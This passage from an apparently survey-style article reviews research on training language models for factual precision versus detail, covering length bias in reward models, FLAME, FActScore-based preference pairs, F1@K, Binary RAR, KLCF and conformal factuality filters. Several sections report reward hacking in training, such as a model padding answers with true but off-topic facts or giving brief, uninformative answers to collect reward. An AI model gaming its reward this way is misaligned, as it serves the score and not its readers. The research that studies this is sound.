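One experiment tested this on trivia questions, where answers are short and length matters little. One version of Llama 2 7B was trained on correct answers to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second version was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it did so more often as familiarity fell. A third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, assigned regardless of familiarity, and its use of the phrase did not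 depend on what it knew. A model's behavior on unfamiliar questions therefore depends on which training examples have cautious answers, not only on how many do.

A reward model can also fail to detect false details. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on text by GPT-3.5 and another on text by the model they were tuning, and scored both sets of text for factual accuracy. The first reward model greatly overestimated the accuracy of unfamiliar claims. Tuning with it raised precision on biographies from 47% to 53%. Tuning with the second raised precision to 64%, with about as many true claims and fewer false ones. A reward model that cannot detect false details may reward them even if it does not favour longer answers.

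### The FLAME remedy

Lin and colleagues changed both stages of training for Llama 2 70B:

1. The model sorts instructions by whether they call for a factual answer.
2. For factual instructions, supervised tuning uses answers that the untuned model wrote itself. For all others, it uses the answers written by people.
3. Preference tuning uses the ordinary pairs and, for factual instructions, additional pairs in which the preferred answer has a larger share of correct facts. They discard an additional pair if its two answers differ too much in general quality.

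The final model's biographies had a precision of 47.9%, compared with 42.3% after standard tuning. Supported claims rose from 24.6 to 25.9, and unsupported ones fell from 35.0 to 28.5. Precision also rose from 41.6% to 48.7% on Alpaca Fact and from 52.9% to 58.9% on FAVA. The judge preferred the final model to the standard one in 51.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons, so the gain in precision did not visibly reduce general quality.

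Changing only the supervised stage raised precision on biographies to 46.3%, and adding only the factual pairs raised it to 44.9%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding unfamiliar training answers. But changing the supervised stage also reduced the number of claims per biography from about 60 to 53, so the effect of familiarity can't be separated from the effect of giving less detail. The pilot study comes closer to separating them, because its two supervised models made similar numbers of claims (35 and 37), and their precision differed by only about 2 points.

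### Preference tuning that reduces errors

Preference tuning reduces errors if the preferred answers are the more accurate ones. When Lin and colleagues used only factual pairs after standard supervised tuning, precision on biographies rose from 44.7% to 47.1%, and the biographies became about 5% shorter. On Alpaca Fact, precision rose from 38.6% to 48.2%, and answers became 23% longer. A model can evidently learn to write longer and more accurate answers, at least to broad questions. However, the judge preferred this model to the standard preference-tuned one in only 41% of comparisons on AlpacaEval.

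In a 2024 experiment with Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, GPT-4 listed the false statements in each answer and rewrote it up to five times to remove them. The researchers trained a reward model to prefer the corrected answers, then used it to tune the two models. On open-domain questions, the average share of false statements in an answer fell from 29.0% to 25.0% for Alpaca and from 30.3% to 25.8% for Vicuna. Answers also became more concise, with less irrelevant content. But on science questions, Alpaca's share of false statements rose slightly, from 13.2% to 13.8%.

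These results show that preference tuning does not always harm accuracy, but they provide little evidence about the effect of ordinary preference data, which nobody has to check for false statements.

### Do raters reward length or coverage?

A defender of preference tuning could argue that answers get longer only because raters want more complete ones. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may be more informative.

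Length-controlled comparisons test part of this reply. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate uses a statistical model to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Fein and colleagues removed the part of each reward model's internal representation that was associated with length, and used the modified reward model to choose the best of 64 answers. The length-controlled win rate rose for four of the five reward models, which suggests that the length bias had been leading them to choose worse answers. In a related result, when Singhal and colleagues compared WebGPT answers within groups of similar length, nearly all of the gain in reward disappeared.

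Controlling for length also removes some of the credit for completeness. If a model adds 100 words of facts the reader wanted, a comparison at equal length largely ignores the improvement. A fall in the win rate after the correction therefore doesn't prove that raters like padding. A better test changes length and content separately. *Judging the Judges* does this with pairs in which one answer is padded with filler and pairs in which one answer is cut short. All five judges preferred the complete answer to the shortened one, with accuracies between 88% and 100%. On the padded pairs, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 penalised the filler, while the other three judges favoured the longer answer regardless of content. Completeness therefore seems to explain the preference for longer answers in some judges but not in others. All five judges are models, so the result may not apply to people.

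Even if raters reward only coverage, the tuned model may still make more false claims, because raters can mistake an unchecked false claim for coverage. Preference tuning added roughly 12 claims to each of Lin and colleagues' biographies, and about 8 of them were unsupported. A preference for padding could do less factual harm, because encouragement and repetition contain few new claims. The reply that raters reward coverage is a good defence of their taste, but not of the resulting model's accuracy.

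### How to isolate the factual cost of a length reward

Suppose that tuning turns model M₀, whose answers have length L₀, into model M₁, whose answers have length L₁. If P(M, L) is the precision of model M at length L, the change in precision has two parts:

P(M₁, L₁) − P(M₀, L₀) = [P(M₀, L₁) − P(M₀, L₀)] + [P(M₁, L₁) − P(M₀, L₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of getting longer answers from the original model, and the second is the effect of tuning at the same length. FLAME reports only their sum. Separating them would require asking the original model for answers as long as the tuned model's and checking both sets for factual errors.

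This would still not show whether the reward for length caused the second part. To test that, researchers would have to tune several copies of one model with the same prompts and the same reward, except for an added term b × length, with b negative in some copies, zero in one and positive in others. The reward without this term should be uncorrelated with length among answers to the same prompt. All training answers should come from the model itself, so that tuning doesn't introduce unfamiliar facts. The researchers would then count supported and unsupported claims, both with no length specified and at several fixed lengths. If precision fell as b rose when no length was specified, but was the same for all copies at a fixed length, the harm would come only from longer answers, and asking for a shorter answer would undo it. If precision also fell at a fixed length, the reward would have made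 the model more likely to guess.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, come closest to this design. They tuned Llama 3.2 3B with a modern reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

The penalty's weight, λ, was set to 0, 4 or 8, with four runs at each setting. The penalty shortened the answers but also made the model express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the decline.

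Lamparth and colleagues argue that when developers stop a model from gaining reward through length, training pushes it towards other features that the reward model favours, such as confidence. This is plausible because the reward models in Fein and colleagues' tests scored confident wrong answers above wrong answers that began with an expression of doubt. However, Lamparth and colleagues did not test a condition that rewards length or count the claims in long answers. Their reward model also belongs to the group that Fein and colleagues found to overcorrect for length on mathematics questions, so the penalty may have strengthened an existing bias towards short answers. Removing an excessive reward for length could have a different effect. Developers who add a length penalty should check factual accuracy directly, because a model that gives shorter answers doesn't necessarily make fewer errors.

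## Training rewards that weigh precision against detail

Developers who want fewer false claims can use factual precision as the training reward. But this encourages short answers, because a single correct claim is enough for the maximum reward. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can state one correct fact much more easily than fifty without a mistake. The reward would have pushed GPT-4o towards its 100-word biographies, which were more precise than its longer ones.

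A model can also raise its precision by padding. If answer B included 50 more statements that nobody would dispute, its precision would rise from 85% to 90% (135/150), but it would still contain the same 15 errors. A good reward has to discourage both padding and leaving out useful facts.

### Preferring the more precise answer

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used factual precision to choose the preferred answers for preference tuning. They sampled several answers to each prompt, scored them with FActScore, and preferred the higher-scoring answer in every pair. They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, with biographies of well-known people and questions about medical conditions. A second version of the method needs no outside source. It turns each claim into a question, has Llama 1 answer it 20 times,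 and scores the claim by the share of answers that match the most common one.

| Training | Biographies: supported | Biographies: unsupported | Medical: supported | Medical: unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, supervised only | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama 1, FActScore pairs | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama 1, confidence pairs | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2, supervised only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
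| Llama 2, FActScore pairs | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2, confidence pairs | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

With FActScore pairs, both models made more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones on both tasks. The total number of claims per biography fell from 26 to 19 for Llama 1 but rose from 17 to 19 for Llama 2, so the method did not simply shorten answers. One reason may be that all the sampled biographies were short paragraphs, so the models had no one-sentence answers to learn from. With the confidence pairs, biographies lost some detail, about three supported claims for Llama 1 and one for Llama 2.

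Human checkers found that Llama 1's accuracy on biographies rose from 58% to 85%, confirming the improvement. The tuned models wrote less naturally, though. GPT-4 rated Llama 1's answers as less conversational after tuning in 31 of 40 cases, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order. The subjects were also well known, so the results may not hold for obscure people.

Chen and colleagues considered shortening a real danger of such pairs. The more precise of two answers is often the shorter one, because it leaves out false statements, and a model can learn to prefer shortness instead of accuracy. They therefore sampled ten answers to each prompt and chose the pair with the largest difference in precision that met two conditions:

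precision of preferred answer − precision of rejected answer > 0.1

|1 − l_c/l_r| ≤ 0.1

Here l_c and l_r are the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. When they differ by about 10% or less, length is a poor guide to which answer is preferred.

Before using these pairs, they had trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the most precise of ten answers, without matching for length. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. Training on the matched pairs then raised precision to 67.8% and supported claims to 25.7. These gains are encouraging, but testing the effect of length matching would require a comparison with unmatched pairs.

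The general quality of the answers fell even though the training pairs were matched for length. GPT-4o preferred the answers to the original model's in only 37.8% of comparisons, down from 51.0% before training on the pairs. Two answers of equal length can differ in how specific and relevant they are, so a model can learn to be vaguer or less relevant without becoming shorter.

### Training towards F1@K

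*FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) includes completeness in the training target. It labels individual answers as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. An answer is good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence is good only if all its claims are supported. The model trains on both kinds of label and on ordinary preference data, then writes new answers for the next round.

This threshold rules out short answers. An answer with S claims, all of them supported, has an F1@100 of 2S/(S + 100), which exceeds 0.75 only if S is above 60. Answer A is therefore a bad example despite its 95% precision, and answer B is a good one. Huang and Chen's printed formula favors long answers even more, because its recall term counts all claims, not only the supported ones. With that formula, an answer with 100 claims passes if its precision is above 60%, rather than the usual 75%. If their software uses the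 printed formula, training has to rely heavily on the sentence labels to discourage false claims.

They tested three models on LongFact prompts that asked for as many details as possible:

| Model | Claims before | Claims after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 66.8 | 135.1 | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 81.5 | 106.7 | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 121.5 | 132.6 | 71.9% | 78.5% |

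Multiplying the number of claims by precision gives a rough estimate of how many are supported, and the rest are errors. Gemma's supported claims rose from about 52 to 108 per answer, and its unsupported ones from about 15 to 28. About 82% of the added claims were supported, so precision rose slightly while errors nearly doubled. Llama 3 had less room to lengthen its answers, and its unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29.

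The sentence labels seem to matter. In tests limited to one round of training, removing them lowered Gemma's precision from 78.4% to 73.3%. Ordinary preference data without factuality labels raised F1@100 from 61.7 to 68.9 but lowered precision from 77.4% to 69.9%. Huang and Chen describe this as an improvement in factuality, which it is by their main measure, but the share of unsupported claims rose from 23% to 30%, much as one would expect from preference data that favours longer answers.

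A target of 100 claims is reasonable when the prompt asks for every available detail, but it would train the model to pad its answer to a question that needs two paragraphs. Huang and Chen labelled some answers by precision and others by recall, and changing the mixture moved the model along a trade-off curve between the two. Someone still has to choose the mixture, and the best choice probably differs between questions.

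### Precision, detail and relevance in one reward

The methods described so far collect answers and label them before each round of training. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the average for their prompt. This gives the model many more chances to find answers that score well for the wrong reasons. The scoring must also be fast, so Chen and colleagues cut VeriScore's checking time from about two minutes per answer to less than five seconds.

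Their reward combines three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims (S in earlier sections), and T is the total number of claims. The reference answer comes from a reference model, and an answer in the wrong format gets −1. The "+ 1" in the first term prevents division by zero, but it also penalizes very short answers. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim earns 0.5 from this term, and an answer with nine earns 0.9. The logarithm gives each additional supported claim a smaller bonus than the one before.

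The table applies the first two terms to answers A and B, with μ set to 0. The last two columns show how likely it must be that one more claim is supported for that claim to raise the expected reward.

| λ | Reward for A | Reward for B | Chance needed, A | Chance needed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.905 | 0.842 | 90.5% | 84.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.935 | 0.886 | 89.5% | 83.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.204 | 1.287 | 81.7% | 75.3% |

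A wins at λ = 0.01 and B at λ = 0.1. The two tie where B's advantage in detail equals A's advantage in precision:

λ × (log 86 − log 20) = 19/21 − 85/101

λ = 0.063/1.459 = 0.043

The last two columns come from comparing the reward before and after adding a claim with probability p of being supported. The addition is worthwhile on average if

(p − F/(T + 1))/(T + 2) + λ × p × log((F + 2)/(F + 1)) > 0

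Even at λ = 0.1, the reward discourages claims that are less than about 75% likely to be supported. It is far stricter than F1@64, which would reward answer A for adding a claim with a 23% chance of being supported. A 75% threshold treats a false claim as about three times as harmful as a missing fact, the two harms discussed in the first section.

The judge's preference can easily outweigh these differences. If μ is 0.1 and the judge prefers B, but not A, to the reference answer, B scores 0.942 and A scores 0.905 even at λ = 0. A judge that favors detail, or simply length, can therefore reward it even without the second term.

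Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of the reward. The results are averages over their six sets of questions, and the win rate compares each trained model with the original.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
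| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone reduced the total number of claims only from about 46 to 40, and the number of supported claims rose. This may be partly because precision started low. When fewer than half of an answer's claims are supported, adding even moderately reliable claims raises the supported share.

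The win rate nevertheless fell to 43.5%, and Chen and colleagues found that some of the facts were less relevant to the question. Adding the detail term made this worse. The model gained 8.3 supported claims and only 0.4 unsupported ones, a marginal precision of 95%, far above its precision elsewhere. It had learned to add true, general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

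This avoids facts exhaustion, because a model that can change the subject has an almost unlimited supply of reliable facts. The ablation therefore shows padding with true but less relevant facts. The shortening that Chen and colleagues also warn about appeared in their supervised stage instead.

Adding the relevance term largely solved the problem. Precision fell slightly, from 69.7% to 68.1%, and the win rate rose to 54.4%. Chen and colleagues present this version, whose reward has no detail term, as their main model. It still produced 23% more supported claims than the original model. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 while keeping the relevance term added 15.2 supported claims and 6.2 unsupported ones per answer, but the win rate dropped below 50% again.

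The evidence has two weaknesses. The training reward and the final test both use VeriScore, though in different implementations, and nobody checked the answers by hand. Amatya and colleagues failed to reproduce the full effect in a shorter run of 400 steps. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca Fact, compared with 21.2 and 19.5 in the original results, and the detail level fell. The smaller training budget could explain the small gains, but the loss of detail is more concerning because F/(T + 1) on its own slightly favours answers with more claims.

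### All-or-nothing rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, proposed a simpler reward called Binary RAR (for "retrieval-augmented reward"). A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved documents. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. (This is a different team, led by Tong Chen. Xilun Chen led the work on the three-part reward.)

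Nothing in this reward gives credit for detail. If each claim has an independent chance e of contradicting the documents, the expected reward is

E[reward] = (1 − e)^T

The expected reward is the chance of an error-free answer, as discussed in the first section. Every claim that might be wrong lowers it, however accurate the others are, and a refusal receives the full reward. This could easily push a model towards short answers more strongly than a precision reward would.

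However, padding an answer does not raise an all-or-nothing reward. Adding the 50 undisputed statements would raise B's precision from 85% to 90%, but its reward would stay at 0 if the documents contradict any of its 15 errors. This is the best argument for such a reward, since padding was the main failure in Xilun Chen's experiments.

Binary RAR is more lenient than it first appears because it does not penalize claims that the documents neither support nor contradict. In Song and colleagues' test, search results contradicted under 3% of claims. If e were 3% instead of 5%, the expected reward for 20 claims would be 0.54 instead of 0.36. This leniency weakens the pressure to shorten answers, but it also means a model can keep an invented detail that is too obscure for any document to contradict. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which a single unsupported sentence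 also reduces the reward to 0.

The main protection against very short answers is a penalty for moving away from the original model. In one comparison, a penalty weight of 0.001 let the model earn reward with brief, uninformative answers, while a weight of 0.003 prevented this. The right weight probably depends on the model, since Tong Chen's team used 0.001 for Qwen3-8B in their main experiments. They also stopped training if the score on any general test fell by more than 10%.

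With these precautions, Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). By comparison, Spataru and colleagues' stopping rule removed about 8 true claims per biography. The average share of false claims in an answer fell from 76.2% to 45.8% on biographies, and from 61.9% to 37.5% when averaged with a second set of questions.

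On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate was nearly unchanged, at 53.9% compared with 54.7%. A reward based on VeriScore reduced false claims almost as much, to 40.6% on average, but its win rate fell to 42.2%. Tong Chen and colleagues conclude that continuous rewards are easier to exploit. That is plausible, but the comparison is not a clear test of the full three-part reward. They don't mention a relevance term when describing the VeriScore baseline, and Xilun Chen had already found in an ablation that rewarding precision without relevance lowers the win rate.

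Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, also used an all-or-nothing reward for facts, but without a penalty for moving away from the original model. Their results show when shorter answers are a worthwhile tradeoff. The estimates for Qwen3-4B below are the average number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct.

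| | Biographies | LongFact | Questions about a supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 16.6 → 8.0 | 22.6 → 14.7 | 8.5 → 4.2 |
| Share correct | 28.7% → 75.7% | 89.9% → 97.3% | 83.6% → 93.1% |
| Estimated correct claims | 4.8 → 6.1 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Estimated incorrect claims | 11.8 → 1.9 | 2.3 → 0.4 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

On biographies, where most claims had been false, the model made about ten fewer false claims and one more correct one. On LongFact, it made two fewer false claims but also about six fewer correct ones. That trade-off is worthwhile only if a false claim is more than three times as harmful as a missing fact. An all-or-nothing reward penalises even a small risk of error, regardless of how useful the claim is to the reader.

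Wang and colleagues tried three ways to keep answers informative:

- A density penalty subtracts up to 0.2 from the reward if a language model judges the answer thin. It penalises missing detail and not surplus detail. The models in the table trained with this penalty and still wrote less.
- A comparison with the original model gives a reward if a judge finds the new answer more informative. It did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge kept preferring the short, accurate answers to the original's long and often false ones.
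- A claim ratio divides the number of claims in the new answer by the number in the original model's answer. This made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three sets of questions.

The claim ratio's failure is unsurprising, because it rewards false claims as much as true ones. A ratio of supported claims would have been a better test. In a smaller comparison, Wang and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims, and claim-level accuracy was slightly higher. This is some evidence that an all-or-nothing score is not much better in itself. The relevance term and the penalty for moving away from the original model may matter more.

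### Rewarding recall of what the model knows

F1@K and the logarithm in the three-part reward treat all subjects alike. A model may know 80 facts about a famous actor and 8 about a local judge, but both rewards encourage the same number of claims for each. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (KLCF), base the target on the model's own knowledge:

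1. The untuned model answers each training question eight times.
2. A program extracts the claims from all eight answers and checks them against Wikipedia.
3. The supported claims, without duplicates and unimportant items, form a checklist for that question.
4. During training, the model earns reward for covering the checklist.

For each item, a program decides whether the new answer agrees with it, contradicts it or leaves it out. If C, D and M are the numbers of items in these three groups, then

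recall reward = C/(C + D + M)

precision reward = C/(C + D)

A third reward covers claims that are not on the list. A small model estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true, and the reward is the average of these estimates. The model was trained on claims that the Wikipedia check had supported or refuted. The total also includes a small reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length.

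The checklist is shorter when the model has little knowledge of a subject, so the model loses no reward for leaving out facts it could not have stated reliably. Once an answer covers the checklist, additional claims earn no more recall reward, and the length penalty directly discourages surplus detail. By contrast, the logarithm in the three-part reward grows more slowly as claims accumulate but never stops growing. KLCF can still reward padding, since a very safe statement raises the average truthfulness score.

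Li and colleagues varied the weights of the three factual rewards while training Qwen2.5-14B. The precision and recall figures below, with K = 32, are for LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. The win rates are against the original model on LongFact.

| Weights: recall, precision, truthfulness | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
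| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 67.9% | 43.4% | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |

The truthfulness reward alone raised precision by 29 points and cut recall almost in half. Among these studies, this is the clearest example of a precision-like reward producing less detailed answers. With the recall reward included, the model gained 12 points of precision and kept its recall. The very high win rates are weaker evidence of improvement because the original model had not been tuned to answer instructions. However, KLCF also improved the instruction-tuned version of the same model, raising its recall on LongFact from 41.2% to 68.6% and its precision from 78.8% to 80.8%.

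The loss of detail depended on the questions. On LongFact, the truthfulness reward alone slightly raised recall, from 61.4% to 63.3%. When Li and colleagues trained the original model with a reward based on FActScore, its recall fell from 66.1% to 53.2% on LongWiki but rose by one or two points on LongFact and Factory. They write that such rewards "consistently sacrifice recall for precision", but their results show this only on LongWiki.

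KLCF also needs no searches during training, so calculating the factual rewards takes 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for a FActScore reward. Preparing the checklists takes about 20 hours, but developers can reuse them. The main limitation, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that KLCF trains the model to state what it already knows but doesn't teach it new facts. The checklist will also leave out an important fact if none of the eight sampled answers mentions it.

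A checklist can instead be based on what the user wants. *From Refuse to Richness* compares a reward for facts alone with rewards that also give credit for covering a rubric of requested information. A rubric is closer to the definition of factual recall, but it may include facts the model doesn't know, which could encourage guessing unless the factual part of the reward is strong enough.

### A re-test of two rewards

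In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with a continuous VeriScore reward and with Binary RAR. They measured F1@K with VeriScore on five sets of questions, including biographies, Alpaca Fact and Factory. The table shows the averages.

| Model | Before | Continuous reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
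| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of reward. Both rewards improved Llama by more than 6 points, had little effect on the two smaller Qwen models, and improved the largest Qwen model by 1 to 2 points. The two rewards never differed by more than 0.7 points on average. These results give little support to the claim that an all-or-nothing reward is clearly better, at least by this measure.

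Luo and colleagues tested both rewards as baselines for their own method, calibration-aware generation, which scored higher than either reward on every model. They had less reason to tune the baselines carefully than their own method, so the small gains may understate what the rewards can do.

In a re-test by Luo and colleagues, Binary RAR barely changed Qwen3-8B's F1@K on biographies, from 39.90 to 40.05. Tong Chen's team had reported 16 fewer claims per biography for the same model and almost no loss of correct ones, which should raise F1@K at any plausible K. With K = 32, for instance, the score calculated from their averages rises from 0.28 to 0.38. F1@K can stay the same when a gain in precision cancels a loss of detail, but that doesn't explain the discrepancy, because Chen's team found almost no loss of detail. The two teams used different training prompts and different evaluators,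 and either could be responsible. The original result may therefore depend on details of the training that a developer would have to get right again for each new model.

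## Leaving uncertain claims out of an answer

The length of an answer depends on many separate decisions about which claims to include. Asking for 100 words instead of 500 affects all of these decisions, so it removes reliable claims along with doubtful ones. A model that could tell which of its claims were doubtful could leave out only those.

### The inclusion threshold

Suppose that a true claim gains the reader g and a false one costs c. (The gain g is the same quantity as the harm from a missing fact in the first section.) If a claim has probability p of being true, including it is worth p × g − (1 − p) × c on average, and omitting it is worth nothing. The model should therefore include the claim if

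p > c/(g + c)

Luo and colleagues derive the same rule to justify their method. If a false claim does six times as much harm as a true one does good, for example, the threshold is 86%.

The 80 claims that answer B adds to answer A have a marginal precision of 82.5%, so including all of them is worthwhile only if the harm from a false claim is less than about 4.7 times the benefit from a true one. But an answer can include some of them and leave out the rest. Suppose that 40 of them each have a 97.5% chance of being true and the other 40 each have a 67.5% chance, which still makes 66 true claims on average. The table shows what each possible answer is worth to a reader for whom c = 6g.

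| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| All of B | 85 | 15 | 85% | −5g |
| A | 19 | 1 | 95% | 13g |
| A and the 40 more reliable claims | 58 | 2 | 97% | 46g |

For this reader, the full answer is slightly worse than no answer, and the selective answer is much better than either A or B. It makes three times as many claims as A and is more precise, so a longer answer isn't necessarily less precise if the model chooses its claims well.

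The rule assumes that a claim's value doesn't depend on the other claims in the answer, but g and c can differ from claim to claim.

### Why the rule needs calibrated confidence

The model doesn't know p and has to estimate it. Its estimates are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims it gives an 80% chance are true. An overconfident model will include too many claims. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk, cites a 2023 experiment in which models explained their reasoning and reported an average confidence of 94%, however good the explanation was. A model that gave each of the 80 claims a 94% chance would include them all at a threshold of 86%, and the reader would lose 18g.

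The estimates have to be calibrated, but they also have to separate true claims from false ones. A model that gave each of the 80 claims an 82.5% chance of being true would be perfectly calibrated as a group, but it would leave them all out and lose the 33g that the more reliable half is worth.

Small errors in the estimates cause limited losses. Luo and colleagues show that if an estimate is wrong by at most ε, the resulting decision loses at most (g + c) × ε in expected value. With c = 6g and an error of up to 10 percentage points, the maximum loss is 0.7g per claim. The model can make the wrong decision only about claims whose true probability is within 10 points of the threshold, where including or omitting a claim makes less difference.

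### Conformal factuality

A developer can avoid relying on the model's stated probabilities by setting the cut-off from labelled examples. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to choose a cut-off with a known error rate. Their method has five steps:

1. GPT-4 answers a question and splits its answer into claims.
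2. Each claim gets a confidence score. The best scoring method they tested has GPT-4 write five more answers to the question and counts how many of them support the claim.
3. For each question in a calibration set, people label the claims as true or false. The program then finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim from that answer.
4. The program sorts these n cut-offs from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted failure rate.
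5. For a new question, it removes all claims that score below this cut-off, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a text.

With 49 calibration questions and α = 20%, the program picks the 40th lowest cut-off. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 50 positions among them. It therefore has a 40 in 50 chance of being no higher than the one the program picked, and in those cases no false claim remains. In general:

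P(the filtered answer contains no false claim) ≥ 1 − α

The 80% guarantee applies to whole answers rather than individual claims, and the one answer in five that fails may contain any number of errors. The guarantee is an average over questions. If 95% of answers about famous people were free of errors and only 65% of those about obscure people were, a set with equal numbers of both would still meet the 80% target. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 questions into halves for calibration and testing, the share of error-free answers varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

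They labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sets by hand:

| Questions | Error-free answers before | Error-free answers after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | about 75% | about 90% | about a quarter |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | about 75% | about 90% | about 10% |

At the 80% target, most biographies lost about half their claims, so the average describes a typical biography rather than a mix of deleted and intact ones. Mohri and Hashimoto do not report factual precision, but they also tested a weaker guarantee that at least a chosen share of an answer's claims, such as 70% for biographies, are true. The filter could then keep more claims, though they describe the gains as small.

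Guaranteeing that a long answer has no errors requires each claim to be very reliable. If errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has an 80% chance of being error-free when each claim is 97.8% reliable, but an answer with 50 claims needs 99.6% reliability per claim for the same chance. This is far above many readers' inclusion threshold, so the filter will remove claims they would have wanted.

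Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, show that a strict guarantee can require leaving out most of an answer's claims. When they applied the method to GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions with a target of 90%, it kept only 24% of the claims. A better score, which combined four simpler ones, raised this to 39%. They also found that the original method was less reliable for biographies of people whose Wikipedia pages had few readers, so the average did hide a difference of the kind described above.

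One solution is to vary the guarantee by question. The program picks the level that should let it keep at least 70% of the claims and reports that level to the user, who can then decide whether, for example, a 63% chance of an error-free answer is good enough. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. The reported levels were mostly between 50% and 85%, and they matched the share of answers that were actually error-free. A language model supplied the labels by comparing each claim with a reference answer, so these results depend on the accuracy of its judgements.

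The guarantee also depends on new questions and answers resembling those in the calibration set. Yi Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* When they calibrated the filter on claims by GPT-4 and used it on answers by a smaller model, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

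An empty answer counts as error-free, so a filter can meet any accuracy target by deleting every claim. Yi Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many answers still contain a claim, and how many contain enough correct information to answer the question. At high accuracy targets, their filters often left answers that were true but useless, even though the models had a suitable reference text.

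### Training a model to meet a requested level

Conformal factuality requires several additional model calls for every answer. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, instead trained the model Mistral 7B to leave out doubtful claims as it writes. The user asks for a biography and specifies a level of factual precision, such as 90%. An answer meets the request if its precision, measured against Wikipedia, is at least that high.

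They made the training examples from the model's own biographies of 500 people:

1. GPT-4 splits a biography into claims.
2. Mistral judges whether each claim is true or false, and the probability it gives to "True" becomes the claim's confidence score.
3. The program removes the claims with the lowest confidence, one at a time, until FActScore finds that the precision of the rest has reached the requested level.
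4. GPT-4 joins the remaining claims, keeping the original wording where possible.
5. Mistral trains on the question, the level and the shortened biography.

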